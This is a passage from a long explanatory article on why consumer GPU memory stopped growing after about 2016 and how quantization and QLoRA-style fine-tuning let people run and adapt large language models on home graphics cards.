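These rates depend a lot on which cards are chosen as the start and end points. Part of the fast early growth in flagships came from the new $1,000 price. The $649 GTX 780, which was closer in price to the 8800 GTX, had 3 GB, and measured to that card, each doubling took more than three years. Growth in the 60 class was also uneven. The RTX 3060 had 12 GB in early 2021, twice as much as the GTX 1060 less than five years before, but its successor went back to 8 GB. Even so, growth slowed sharply after 2015 or 2016 by every measure, and it slowed most in the cheaper classes.

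### Chip sizes and bus widths

A card's memory capacity depends on how many memory chips its bus has room for and how much each chip holds, so the growth since 2006 can be divided between these two factors.

TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 280* lists a 512-bit bus for that card, as wide as the RTX 5090's. Both cards have sixteen memory chips, so the growth from 1 GB to 32 GB came entirely from the capacity of each chip, which rose from 64 MB to 2 GB.

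Memory chip capacity doubled about every two years at first. New GeForce cards had 128 MB chips in 2010, 256 MB in 2012, 512 MB in 2014 and 1 GB in 2016. The first desktop GeForce card with 2 GB chips was the RTX 3060 in 2021, and the RTX 50 desktop cards still use them. A few flagships, including the GTX Titan and the RTX 3090, got more memory from chips on both sides of the board.

In the 60 class, the bus also shrank. The GTX 1060 had a 192-bit bus and six 1 GB chips. The RTX 3060 had the same bus width and six 2 GB chips, which made 12 GB. For the RTX 4060, NVIDIA cut the bus to 128 bits, which has room for only four chips, and the card ended up with 8 GB. The 70 class went from a 256-bit bus to a 192-bit one in the same generation. In both classes the chips doubled in size between 2016 and 2025, but cards had fewer of them:

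60 class: 6 GB × 2 × (128 ÷ 192) = 8 GB

70 class: 8 GB × 2 × (192 ÷ 256) = 12 GB

NVIDIA made up for the narrower bus with a bigger cache on the GPU. Burnes (2023), in *A Deeper Look At VRAM On GeForce RTX 40 Series Graphics Cards*, describes how NVIDIA engineers compared the RTX 4060 Ti, which has 32 MB of level-2 cache, with a special version that had only 2 MB. The larger cache cut memory bus traffic by just over half on average and raised frame rates by up to 34%. NVIDIA estimated that the card's 288 GB/s of bandwidth was equivalent to 554 GB/s on the previous generation.

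The cache helps games because they reuse much of the same data, but it does little for language models, whose weights are far too large to fit in it. People who run these models therefore get the lower capacity and bandwidth of a narrow bus, with very little of the benefit that made it acceptable to players.

### Consoles

Before 2020, card memory grew mainly because of games, and developers design large games around the current consoles. A game can fairly easily run at a lower resolution on a weaker GPU, but its memory use is harder to reduce if the developers planned for a certain level of detail. TechSpot therefore compared twenty years of GeForce cards with the consoles of their time, looking at what a buyer could get for roughly the price of a console.

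The Xbox 360 launched in 2005 at $300 with 512 MB of memory. A GeForce card at that price typically had 256 MB, and only a special version of the flagship 7800 GTX matched the console. Three years later the GTX 260 had 896 MB, and even the very cheap GT 220 came with 512 MB.

Card memory also grew after the PlayStation 4 launched in 2013 with 8 GB. Most GeForce cards then had about 2 GB. A year later NVIDIA offered 4 GB at a comparable price, and by 2016 it offered 8 GB, with 6 GB on the cheaper GTX 1060.

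The PlayStation 5 came out in 2020 with 16 GB of memory and cost $400 in its cheaper version, or about $500 in 2025 money. Graphics cards at that price had 6 GB just before the launch and 8 GB just after it. Two to three years later, the RTX 4070 had only 12 GB and the RTX 4060 had 8 GB. Their 2025 successors, the RTX 5070 and RTX 5060, had the same amounts. TechSpot calls this a clear failure to keep up and says the RTX 5060 should have had at least 12 GB.

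Consoles have unified memory, which weakens the comparison. A console's 16 GB also has to hold the operating system and the parts of the game that a PC keeps in system RAM, so a PC card needs somewhat less than 16 GB to match it. But the Xbox 360 and the PlayStation 4 also had unified memory, so this doesn't explain why the pattern changed.

A GeForce card matched the PlayStation 5 on TechSpot's terms. The 16 GB version of the RTX 4060 Ti came out in July 2023 for $500, less than three years after the console. TechSpot mentions the card but gives it little weight, since most mid-range models had 12 GB or less. AMD kept closer to the old pattern, so the break after 2020 was mostly in NVIDIA's main models. AMD's RX 6800 launched in the same month as the PlayStation 5 with 16 GB for $579, and its RX 7800 XT had 16 GB for $499 in 2023.

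TechSpot also compares each class with the flagship of its series. Over the six generations from 2013 to 2022, the 60 class had 41% of the flagship's memory on average, while the RTX 5060 has 25% of the RTX 5090's. This share reflects the gap between the two cards more than the amount of memory on the cheaper one. It was 33% for the RTX 4060, which has 8 GB like the RTX 5060, and fell only because the flagship got more memory. The share was even lower in 2015, at 17%, when the GTX 960 had 2 GB and the Titan X had 12 GB.

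### Data-centre GPUs

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs started with about as much memory as its gaming cards, but their memory then grew faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech group collected the specifications of 102 of these GPUs, released between 2007 and 2025, and fitted an exponential curve to each measure. Across all 102, memory size doubled every 3.29 years and memory bandwidth every 3.41 years. Computing speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years for 32-bit ones.

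From the 8800 GTX to the RTX 5090, memory on GeForce flagships doubled every 3.4 years on average, nearly the same rate as for data-centre GPUs overall, but most of the GeForce growth came early. When Del Sozzo and colleagues looked at only the fastest data-centre GPU of each year, they found that memory doubled every 2.66 years.

In 2017 the top data-centre GPU, the V100, had 16 GB, and a home user could buy a Titan with 12 GB. In 2020 the A100 had 80 GB and the RTX 3090 had 24 GB. By 2025 the B300 was listed with 270 GB, more than eight times the RTX 5090's 32 GB.

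Much of this gap comes from HBM, the stacked memory in data-centre GPUs. Capacity grew by 31.8% a year on GPUs with HBM, and roughly 14 percentage points more slowly on data-centre GPUs with GDDR, the type of memory in gaming cards. At that slower rate, capacity doubles about every four years, which is fairly close to the 4.9 years for GeForce flagships since 2013. Gaming cards therefore fell behind partly because they kept using GDDR.

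Data-centre customers also paid for the extra memory. The launch price of the fastest GPU rose by 22.7% a year, while memory per dollar rose by only 5.8% a year. Memory per dollar rose slightly faster for GeForce flagships, by about 8.6% a year from the GTX Titan (6 GB for $1,000) to the RTX 5090 (32 GB for $2,000). In the 60 class, it rose by about 1% a year from the $249 GTX 1060 in 2016 to the $299 RTX 5060 in 2025. None of these figures are adjusted for inflation.

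### Neural networks

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a neural network, now known as AlexNet, that was already too large for a single consumer card. Its wide margin of victory persuaded many researchers that large neural networks trained on GPUs were worth pursuing.

AlexNet had about 60 million parameters, which take up only 240 MB at 32 bits each. Training also needs memory for the intermediate results of every image in a batch, and the network was too large to train on one GTX 580, even the version with 3 GB instead of the usual 1.5. The researchers used two of these cards and put half of the network's filters on each. The cards exchanged data only at certain layers, to limit traffic between them. Training took five to six days. The split network's error rate was 1.7 percentage points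 lower than that of a network with half as many filters on one card.

Language models later grew much faster than this. Dürrmeier and Lerner list the layer dimensions of the OpenAI models they tested, which determine a model's size. Inside the model, a list of d numbers represents each token. Attention uses four d × d tables of numbers, and the rest of the layer uses two d × 4d tables in these early designs, for a total of 12d² parameters per layer.

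GPT-2, from 2019, has a width d of 1,600 and 48 layers, which gives 12 × 1,600² × 48, or about 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, from 2020, has a d of 12,288 and 96 layers, which gives about 174 billion, close to the official 175 billion. The width grew 7.7 times, which made the model 59 times as large because the number of parameters depends on the square of the width. Doubling the number of layers brought the total increase to about 118 times.

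At 16 bits per parameter, GPT-2 takes 3 GB and fits on a GTX 1060. GPT-3 takes 350 GB, which would need fifteen RTX 3090s. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, but no consumer card could have held a model of that size in 2020, and none can now. The largest open-weight models are now bigger than GPT-3. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has about a trillion.

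Models also started to handle much longer texts, and the KV cache grows with the length of the text. GPT-2 could take in 1,024 tokens and GPT-3 2,048, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from 2025, takes 131,072. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that the longest context windows grew about thirtyfold a year.

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of a model released little more than a year earlier, while the memory on a GeForce flagship grew by a third between 2020 and 2025. If GeForce memory had kept doubling every two years, as it did before 2013, it still would not have kept up with the largest models, but it would have made a big difference to what people can run at home. At the 60 class's pace of growth before 2016, the RTX 5060 would have had over 100 GB.

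### The case that NVIDIA protects its workstation cards

There are two competing explanations for why memory on ordinary cards levelled off. One is that NVIDIA limits the memory of GeForce cards so that businesses will buy its professional cards. The other is that adding more memory became expensive, and most players didn't need it.

The workstation cards are the main evidence for deliberate limits. NVIDIA sells them to engineers, film studios and AI developers, and they use the same GPU designs as GeForce flagships. This table pairs cards of both kinds that share a design:

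| GPU design | GeForce card | Workstation card | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TU102 (2018) | RTX 2080 Ti, 11 GB | Quadro RTX 6000, 24 GB | 2.2 |
| GA102 (2020) | RTX 3090, 24 GB | RTX A6000, 48 GB | 2 |
| AD102 (2022) | RTX 4090, 24 GB | RTX 6000 Ada, 48 GB | 2 |
| GB202 (2025) | RTX 5090, 32 GB | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, 96 GB | 3 |

NVIDIA also sold a 48 GB card with the 2018 chip, the Quadro RTX 8000, which complicates the step from 24 to 48 GB. Counting that card, the top workstation card stayed at 48 GB for about seven years and then doubled.

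The RTX 6000 Ada has 18,176 cores, 11% more than the RTX 4090, and the same 384-bit bus. Its memory bandwidth is slightly lower, at 960 GB/s against 1,008. It launched at $6,800, more than four times the RTX 4090's $1,599. Buyers also get error-correcting memory, drivers that NVIDIA certifies for professional software, and a card that fits more easily into a machine with several GPUs. But for someone who wants to run a large model, the main reason to pay the difference is its 48 GB of memory.

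The same thing happens further down the range. The RTX 4500 Ada has the same chip, 7,680 cores and 192-bit bus as the RTX 4070 Ti, but 24 GB of memory instead of 12. It launched at about $2,250, compared with $799 for the GeForce card.

NVIDIA can limit the memory on GeForce cards without affecting most players, because few games use more than 16 GB. Players would notice slower chips at once. Companies that work with large models or detailed 3D scenes need more memory, so the limit separates the two markets. NVIDIA also separates them through its GeForce driver licence, which has forbidden most use in data centres since the end of 2017.

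The removal of NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, is weaker evidence that NVIDIA limits consumer cards to protect its professional line. NVLink made it easier to spread a large model over two cards. According to NVIDIA's comparison page, the RTX 3090 supported it and no RTX 40 or RTX 50 card does. But NVIDIA also removed it from the RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card of the same generation as the RTX 40 series, which it would have had less reason to do if it were trying to push people towards workstation cards.

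### The case from costs

TechSpot, one of NVIDIA's harshest critics on memory, also provides much of the argument that costs matter. It estimates that the GPU in a 70-class card cost NVIDIA about $40 to make in 2016 and costs about $140 now. If NVIDIA keeps half of the selling price as profit, the extra $100 adds $200 to the price of the card.

The increase comes from the price of silicon wafers. In a 2026 article, TechSpot estimates that TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's current GPUs, charged about $6,000 for a wafer on its most advanced process in 2016 and about $18,000 in 2022, when the RTX 40 series came out on a 4-nanometre process. TechSpot concludes that NVIDIA wouldn't accept lower margins, so players got less hardware for their money. It cites the RTX 5070's narrower bus as an example.

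Memory controllers and the circuits that drive the wires hardly shrink on newer processes, so a bus of the same width takes up nearly as much silicon as before, at a much higher price per square millimetre. This makes wide buses especially expensive. AMD tried to get around the problem in its RX 7000 series by putting the memory controllers on separate small chips made with an older, cheaper process. The flagship of that series had a 384-bit bus and 24 GB of memory.

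Burnes gives NVIDIA's explanation, which is mainly about the limits of memory chips and buses. In 2023 GDDR6 chips came in 1 GB and 2 GB sizes, and the larger ones cost more. NVIDIA says it couldn't mix sizes, so the 128-bit RTX 4060 Ti could have 8 GB or 16 GB but not 12 GB. The same limits explain why the 16 GB RTX 4060 Ti had more memory than the faster and more expensive RTX 4070 Ti, which confused many buyers. The 4070 Ti's 192-bit bus led to 12 GB.

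This is accurate, but it leaves out NVIDIA's own choices. NVIDIA could have put chips on both sides of the RTX 4070 Ti for 24 GB, as it did with the RTX 4500 Ada. It also chose the bus width. Burnes says the company picked 128 bits for the 60 class as the best balance of performance, price and power use, mainly for people who play at 1080p.

Chip density is a stronger argument, because neither NVIDIA nor AMD controls it. For most of the period, the largest available chip held 2 GB. But NVIDIA put 2 GB chips on Quadro cards in 2018 and did not put them on a desktop GeForce card until 2021. In 2025 it again put the new 3 GB chips in workstation cards and laptops first. Cost may explain both delays, since new chips are scarce and expensive at first and workstation buyers pay enough to cover them. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo*, reports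 that 3 GB chips cost two to three times as much as 2 GB ones, and that this has delayed a refresh of the RTX 50 series. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 24GB May Replace 16GB Card Right After Christmas*, still expects one 24 GB card this winter.

### Cheap 16 GB cards and what games use

The two versions of the RTX 4060 Ti have the same GPU and differ almost only in memory, which makes them a good comparison. TechSpot gives the launch prices as $400 for 8 GB and $500 for 16 GB. The 16 GB card sold so poorly that NVIDIA cut its price to $450. In 2025 the RTX 5060 Ti came out at $379 with 8 GB and $429 with 16 GB, the same $50 gap.

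That $50 had to cover four extra memory chips, a more complicated board and everyone's profit, so doubling the memory of a small card was cheap in those years. This suggests that memory itself was not too expensive. NVIDIA was also willing to sell 16 GB to buyers with little money, which suggests that it does not withhold memory from everyone.

TechSpot blames the poor sales on the card's price, and says it was bad value even after the price cut. The card had a modest GPU and cost nearly as much as the faster RTX 4070, so its sales are weak evidence about whether players wanted more memory, or what they would have paid for it on a better card.

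In 2023 NVIDIA said that the 8 GB and 16 GB versions performed the same in most games at maximum settings, and that a few games ran best at "High" on the 8 GB card and "Ultra" on the 16 GB one. A year later TechSpot measured memory use in twelve recent games on an RTX 4090, whose 24 GB left the games plenty of room. Testers restarted the game after each settings change and played for at least ten minutes.

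Several games went past 8 GB even at 1080p, the lowest resolution in the test. *Ratchet & Clank: Rift Apart* used 8 GB at medium settings, 10 GB at "very high" and 11.2 GB with ray tracing. *Cyberpunk 2077* stayed within 8 GB on "ultra" settings at 1080p and 1440p, but ray tracing raised its use to 11 or 12 GB. At 4K with ray tracing and frame generation, it used 16.5 GB. *Starfield* needed very little at 1080p and 1440p.

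Burnes notes that memory use is hard to measure from outside a game, because games often reserve more than they need. This applies to some extent to TechSpot's figures, although the testers tried to separate memory in use from memory only reserved. Comparing frame rates on the two RTX 4060 Ti cards avoids the problem. In *Horizon Forbidden West* at 1440p and "very high" settings, with upscaling on, the 16 GB card averaged 73 frames per second and the 8 GB card 49. Lowering the settings one step made the game playable on 8 GB.

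So the claim that games needed no more memory was largely true of cards with 16 GB, but not of cards with 8 GB. By 2024, 8 GB was holding back players who wanted high settings, and TechSpot recommended a minimum of 12 GB and a target of 16 GB. Hardly any game needed more than 16 GB, which explains why NVIDIA saw little demand from players for a 24 GB card in the 70 class, but not why it kept selling 8 GB cards for $300 to $400.

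### AMD and Intel

AMD and Intel sell far fewer professional GPUs than NVIDIA, so they have less reason to limit memory on gaming cards. If protecting professional sales were the only reason for the limits, their gaming cards should have much more memory than NVIDIA's, and if cost were the only reason, they should have about as much.

AMD's cards have usually had more memory for the price than Nvidia's. The RX 7900 XTX had 24 GB for $999 in 2022, when the only new GeForce card with that much cost $1,599, and the RX 7600 XT had 16 GB for $329 in 2024. But AMD also kept selling 8 GB cards, including a version of the RX 9060 XT in 2025, and it never offered a gaming card with more than 24 GB. Its 2025 flagship went back to a single chip with a 256-bit bus and 16 GB. AMD had good reason to use memory to win over buyers, but it still thought that 8 GB was enough at the bottom of its range and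 that a very wide bus wasn't worth the cost at the top.

Like NVIDIA, AMD keeps its largest capacities for professional cards, but its markup is much smaller. The Radeon AI PRO R9700 has the same chip as the RX 9070 XT and twice the memory, 32 GB. It launched at about $1,300, compared with $599 for the gaming card.

Intel entered the market in 2022 with almost no share to lose. Its Arc A770 had 16 GB for $349, and the Arc B580 of December 2024 had 12 GB on a 192-bit bus for $249, $50 less than the 8 GB RTX 4060. The B580 may not have been profitable, since its GPU measures 272 square millimetres, against about 159 for the RTX 4060's, and both are made on similar TSMC processes. Intel was probably accepting thin margins to gain customers. It too paired this chip with 24 GB only on a workstation card, the Arc Pro B60.

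### Cards that others rebuilt

Workshops in China have moved GPUs from RTX 4090 cards to new boards with room for memory chips on both sides. With modified firmware, the rebuilt cards work with 48 GB and cost less than an RTX 6000 Ada. Demand for them is strong in China, partly because US export rules keep NVIDIA's most powerful GPUs out of the country. Others have used denser chips to double the memory of older cards, taking the RTX 3070 from 8 GB to 16 GB and the RTX 2080 Ti from 11 GB to 22 GB.

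These cards show that the GPU itself doesn't set the memory limit, because the same chip from an ordinary gaming card can use twice as much. They are weaker evidence about cost, since a workshop starts from a finished RTX 4090 and its prices reflect scarcity.

NVIDIA's partners, the companies that build most GeForce cards, used to openly sell versions with twice the standard memory. These included the 3 GB GTX 580 that Krizhevsky and his colleagues used, and versions of the GTX 680 and GTX 960. No partner has sold an RTX 4090 with 48 GB, although many people would have bought one for AI work for well over $1,599. The most likely reason is that NVIDIA doesn't allow it. For the top cards, protecting the workstation line explains the memory limit better than cost does.

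Protecting professional sales is a less likely reason for the 8 GB on 60-class cards. NVIDIA sold 16 GB on a small GPU for $50 extra, so it evidently didn't see such a card as a threat to those sales. A $300 card more likely has 8 GB because its maker expects buyers at that price to compare frame rates and prices first, and because $50 is a large part of $300. AMD also put 8 GB on its cheapest cards, and it has no large workstation business to protect.

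## 2022 to 2024: shrinking models to fit the card

In 2022, open models of GPT-3's size needed far more memory than any home computer had. Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers that May, and BigScience, an international research collaboration, published BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, in July. At 16 bits per weight, each takes about 350 GB. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) reports that running OPT-175B took five NVIDIA A100s with 80 GB each, while the largest consumer cards had 24 GB.

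Meta then published LLaMA in February 2023, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It had trained the models on much more text than was usual for their size, and reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Meta intended the weights only for researchers, but someone posted them online within about a week. In March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which could run the smallest LLaMA on a laptop by storing each weight in roughly 4 bits. The 13B model takes 26 GB at 16 bits per weight, slightly too much for a 24 GB RTX 3090, but only about 7 GB at a little over 4 bits, which leaves plenty of room on a 12 GB RTX 3060.

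### How quantization works

A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 different values, but a 4-bit number can take only sixteen. Quantization software therefore splits the weights into small blocks and stores one higher-precision number, called the scale, for each block. It stores each weight as a small whole number, roughly the weight divided by the scale.

In this example, the largest weight in a block of eight is 0.42. Four bits can store the whole numbers from −7 to 7, so the software divides 0.42 by 7 to get a scale of 0.06. It then divides every weight by 0.06 and rounds the result. When the GPU needs the weights, it multiplies the whole numbers by 0.06. The last two columns of the table show the same calculation with 0.42 replaced by an unusually large weight, 2.10, which raises the scale to 0.30.

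| Weight | Stored | Restored | Stored, with the outlier | Restored, with the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.00 |
| −0.31 | −5 | −0.30 | −1 | −0.30 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.42 (or 2.10) | 7 | 0.42 | 7 | 2.10 |
| −0.20 | −3 | −0.18 | −1 | −0.30 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.30 |
| −0.04 | −1 | −0.06 | 0 | 0.00 |
| −0.36 | −6 | −0.36 | −1 | −0.30 |

Rounding can move a weight by at most half the scale, which is 0.03 in the ordinary block. The average error there is 0.011. Changing one weight to an outlier raises the average error to 0.059, about five times as much. The other seven weights now all round to −1, 0 or 1, so most of the sixteen possible values go unused.

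With smaller blocks, an outlier reduces the precision of fewer weights, but every block needs its own scale. With 64 weights to a block and a 16-bit scale, the scales add a quarter of a bit per weight. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *The case for 4-bit precision*, found the extra storage well worthwhile, since cutting the block from 1,024 weights to 64 raised the accuracy of 4-bit models almost as much as going from 4 bits to 5.

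### Keeping outliers at higher precision

Outliers also turn up in a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates from the text. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) wanted to do the multiplications themselves in 8 bits, which meant rounding the activations as well as the weights. Existing methods worked only on small models. They found that at around 6.7 billion parameters, every layer begins to produce some activations up to 20 times as large as the others.

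The damage from rounding was measured in perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts a text. Lower is better, and a model that guessed evenly among ten tokens at every step would score 10. A 13B model scored 12.45 at full precision and 19.08 after plain 8-bit rounding, which was worse than a model half its size rounded the same way.

A text of 2,048 tokens produced up to 150,000 outliers in the 13B model, but they were easy to isolate because they all fell in at most seven of the thousands of positions in the list of numbers that represents a token. Setting outlier positions to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while zeroing the same number of random positions raised it by about 0.1%.

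LLM.int8() therefore multiplies those few positions in 16 bits and everything else in 8. This takes about 0.1% more memory and brought the 13B model's perplexity back to 12.45. The method shrank BLOOM by a factor of 1.96, to about 180 GB, which fits on a server with eight 24 GB gaming cards.

### Correcting errors weight by weight

GPTQ, which Frantar and colleagues released two months later, goes below 8 bits by making rounding errors cancel. Suppose two weights multiply inputs that usually rise and fall together. If rounding lowers one weight by 0.02, raising the other by 0.02 leaves their combined output almost unchanged. GPTQ runs 128 passages of ordinary web text through the model to find which inputs move together. Then, in each layer, it rounds the weights in turn, adjusting the unrounded ones after each step.

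An earlier method chose the best weight to round next at every step, which was far too slow for billions of weights. Frantar and colleagues found that rounding in a fixed order worked nearly as well, which let them reuse most of the calculation across a whole table of weights. They quantized OPT-175B in about four hours on a single A100.

The 16-bit model had a perplexity of 8.34. Plain rounding to 4 bits raised it to 10.54, worse than the unrounded 13B model from the same family, while GPTQ kept it at 8.37. At 3 bits, plain rounding made the model useless, with a perplexity of about 7,300, while GPTQ kept it to 8.68. The 3-bit version took 63 GB, plus 9 GB for the KV cache at 2,048 tokens, so it fitted on one 80 GB card instead of five.

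On two 48 GB workstation cards, the same model generated a token every 130 milliseconds, compared with 589 milliseconds on eight cards at 16 bits. Two such cards were still too expensive for most home users, but the same idea could be applied to the smaller LLaMA models.

### The formats in llama.cpp

Home users mostly encountered quantization through llama.cpp and its file names, such as Q4_0 and Q4_K_M. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes how these formats store weights. Q4_0, an early format, groups weights into blocks of 32 that share a scale. Each block takes 128 bits for the weights and 16 for the scale, or 4.5 bits per weight. Q4_1 adds an offset to each block, which helps when the weights aren't centred on zero.

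The newer "K" formats group 256 weights into a superblock, divide it into smaller groups with their own scales, and quantize the scales too. They also mix precisions. For example, Q4_K_M (M for medium) stores some of the more sensitive tables in 6 bits and the rest in 4. Volunteers developed these formats through discussions and code on GitHub, and according to *Llamas on the Web* (2026), nobody explicitly explained the reasons for the K-format design.

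Kurt tested thirteen formats on Llama 3.1 8B with five benchmarks. The table lists some of these formats, with their scores on GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and MMLU (general knowledge). The file sizes follow from Kurt's compression figures. Because the model has about 8 billion parameters, each gigabyte of file size corresponds to roughly one bit per weight.

| Format | File | GSM8K | MMLU | Average of five tests |
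|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 16.1 GB | 77.6 | 63.5 | 69.5 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 GB | 77.5 | 63.4 | 69.4 |
| Q5_0 | 5.6 GB | 79.1 | 63.2 | 69.9 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 GB | 77.4 | 62.4 | 69.2 |
| Q3_K_L | 4.3 GB | 74.1 | 62.3 | 68.8 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.7 GB | 68.3 | 59.3 | 65.5 |

The scores hardly change down to about 5 bits. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so each score has a standard error of a little over one point. Q5_0's lead over the original is therefore probably chance, but the nine-point fall at Q3_K_S is not.

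### Four bits at equal memory

Kurt kept the model fixed and varied the number of bits per parameter. Someone with a 24 GB card can use the memory for more parameters or for more bits for each one. A 30B model at 8 bits and a 60B model at 4 bits both take 30 GB. In 2022, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer investigated which is better.

"The case for 4-bit precision: k-bit Inference Scaling Laws" reports more than 35,000 experiments on five families of models, including OPT, BLOOM and GPT-2, with between 19 million and 176 billion parameters and between 3 and 16 bits per weight. It plots each combination's accuracy on four tests, one of predicting the last word of a passage and three of common sense, against the total number of bits in the model.

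Among models of the same total size in memory, accuracy rose steadily as precision fell from 16 bits per weight to 4 and the number of parameters grew. At 3 bits accuracy fell, and the largest OPT and Pythia models did little better than guessing. Only BLOOM-176B did better at 3 bits than at 4, and the difference was small and not significant. Storing the 2% of weights most affected by outliers in 16 bits made the 3-bit models more stable, but 4-bit models were still more accurate.

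Dettmers and Zettlemoyer recommended 4 bits by default, but higher precision when a card had memory to spare and the next larger model would not fit. Models come in only a few sizes, and a 48 GB card, for example, could hold a 66B model at 5 bits but not a 175B model at 4 bits.

The experiments had limits that matter more now. The tests needed only very short answers, and the comparison included the weights but not the KV cache. The main results also came from simple rounding, without the corrections that GPTQ makes.

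### Fine-tuning on one card

Many people want to adapt a model as well as run it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Training calculates a gradient for each weight, a number that indicates which way and how strongly to change it. The usual optimizer, Adam, also keeps two running averages of past gradients. The weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each and the averages take 4 bytes each, or 12 bytes per weight. For LLaMA 65B the total is 780 GB, which *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) gives as the minimum for ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning.

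LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids most of this by leaving the original weights alone. Next to each large table of weights W, it adds two thin tables, L₁ and L₂, and trains only those:

output = XW + s·XL₁L₂

Here X is the input and s is a fixed number that sets the strength of the change. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights. Two thin tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, have about 131,000 in total, or 0.8% as many. Only the two thin tables need gradients and running averages.

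The frozen weights still have to be in memory, and QLoRA stores them in 4 bits. Its NF4 format has sixteen values spaced to suit a bell curve, so they are closer together near zero, where most weights are. For each calculation, the GPU converts the 4-bit weights it is using back to 16 bits. QLoRA also quantizes the scaling factors, which reduces their storage from 0.5 to 0.127 bits per weight and saves about 3 GB on a 65B model. If the card runs short of memory during a long example, the software moves the optimizer's data to system RAM until the card needs it.

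The 4-bit weights of a 7B LLaMA took about 5 GB, and the trainable tables took 26 MB. The gradients flowing through the model took 567 MB, or 18 MB if the software recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them. A 65B model needed less than 48 GB, and a 33B model fitted in 24 GB. The researchers trained their 33B chatbot, Guanaco, in under 12 hours on a single consumer card.

*QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs* reported that its 65B model reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a chatbot benchmark judged by GPT-4, but warned that such benchmarks were not trustworthy. The memory savings are easier to accept because they follow from arithmetic.

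QLoRA helps more with training a model than with running it afterward. As *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) explains, QLoRA converts the model back to higher precision before adding the trained changes, so the owner has to quantize it again to get a small file. QA-LoRA, a later method, trains the changes so that they can be merged directly into the 4-bit weights.

### Reasoning models and the 4-bit rule

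The 2022 rule still holds for many everyday jobs. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) tested recent Qwen models on data-processing tasks using one 24 GB GPU. A 9B model scored 80.0% at 4 bits and 81.3% at 16 bits, a gap too small to show any effect of precision. The 4-bit version needed about 6.5 GB and was more accurate, smaller and faster than a 4B model at 16 bits. The best results came from larger quantized models.

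Larger models can be slower even when they fit. In tests for *Bench360* (2025), quantization let models two to four times as large fit in 24 GB. These often scored higher, but the time and energy per token rose by more than 350% in some cases. *Bench360* attributes the increase to the additional arithmetic. Arithmetic takes only a small share of the time for a single user, though, so part of the delay may come from software that unpacks 4-bit weights slowly.

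The rule does worse with reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, so the KV cache can outgrow the weights. Qwen3-4B's weights take 2.5 GB at 4 bits, and the cache for 32,000 tokens takes another 4.4 GB, so using fewer bits for the weights saves a smaller share of the total memory. Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2025) repeated the equal-memory comparison in *Not All Bits Are Equal*, using Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B and counting the cache as well.

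Using 4 bits was again the best choice in most cases on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but not on the 2025 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians. On the AIME, the 8B model at 8 bits consistently beat the 14B model at 4 bits, although their weights take almost the same memory. The 32B model at 4 bits (18 GB) scored lower than the 14B model at 8 bits and the 8B model at 16 bits, which each take about 15 GB.

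Kim and colleagues suggest that solving maths problems depends on exact weights, while answering knowledge questions benefits from having more weights. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the result needs confirming on other kinds of maths, but it directly contradicts the 2022 finding on a task that many people now care about.

Reasoning gets much worse below 4 bits. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested small models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. They used AWQ, which protects the weights that matter most on sample text. Averaged over five benchmarks, the 1.5B model scored 48.7 at 16 bits, 47.4 at 4 bits and 32.1 at 3 bits. Scores fell up to four times as much on the hardest tasks as on the easier ones. Storing the KV cache in 4 bits lowered scores by 1% or less, which is useful when memory runs short on long answers.

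In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) tested the same 1.5B model on 500 maths problems. Going from 16 bits to 3 cut its accuracy from 85.6% to 47.0% and lengthened its average working from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. The 3-bit model had reached the correct result and then dropped it in 139 of its 265 wrong answers, compared with 19 of 72 at 16 bits.

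The two versions differed most where several next words were about equally likely. At those points, the 3-bit model more often produced words like "wait" and "but", which start a new line of reasoning. Making 50 such words slightly less likely shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23%, and accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved. Larger models are somewhat less affected. For example, a 14B model lost only 4% at 3 bits.

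### Losses that averages hide

Most claims that models lose almost no quality at 4 bits rest on average scores, but a small average loss can include a large loss on a particular task. In Kurt's results, for example, Q3_K_S lost 4 points on average, but more than 9 on maths problems and less than 1 on a multiple-choice test of common sense.

The objection is stronger for long texts. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025), Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues tested five Llama and Qwen models on tasks that included finding facts in up to 128,000 tokens of text and answering questions about whole novels. Performance fell by less than 1% on average with both 8-bit methods. At 4 bits, it fell by 1.8% with AWQ, 2.7% with GPTQ and 6.9% with NF4, the format from QLoRA. NF4 is the default 4-bit option in some widely used software.

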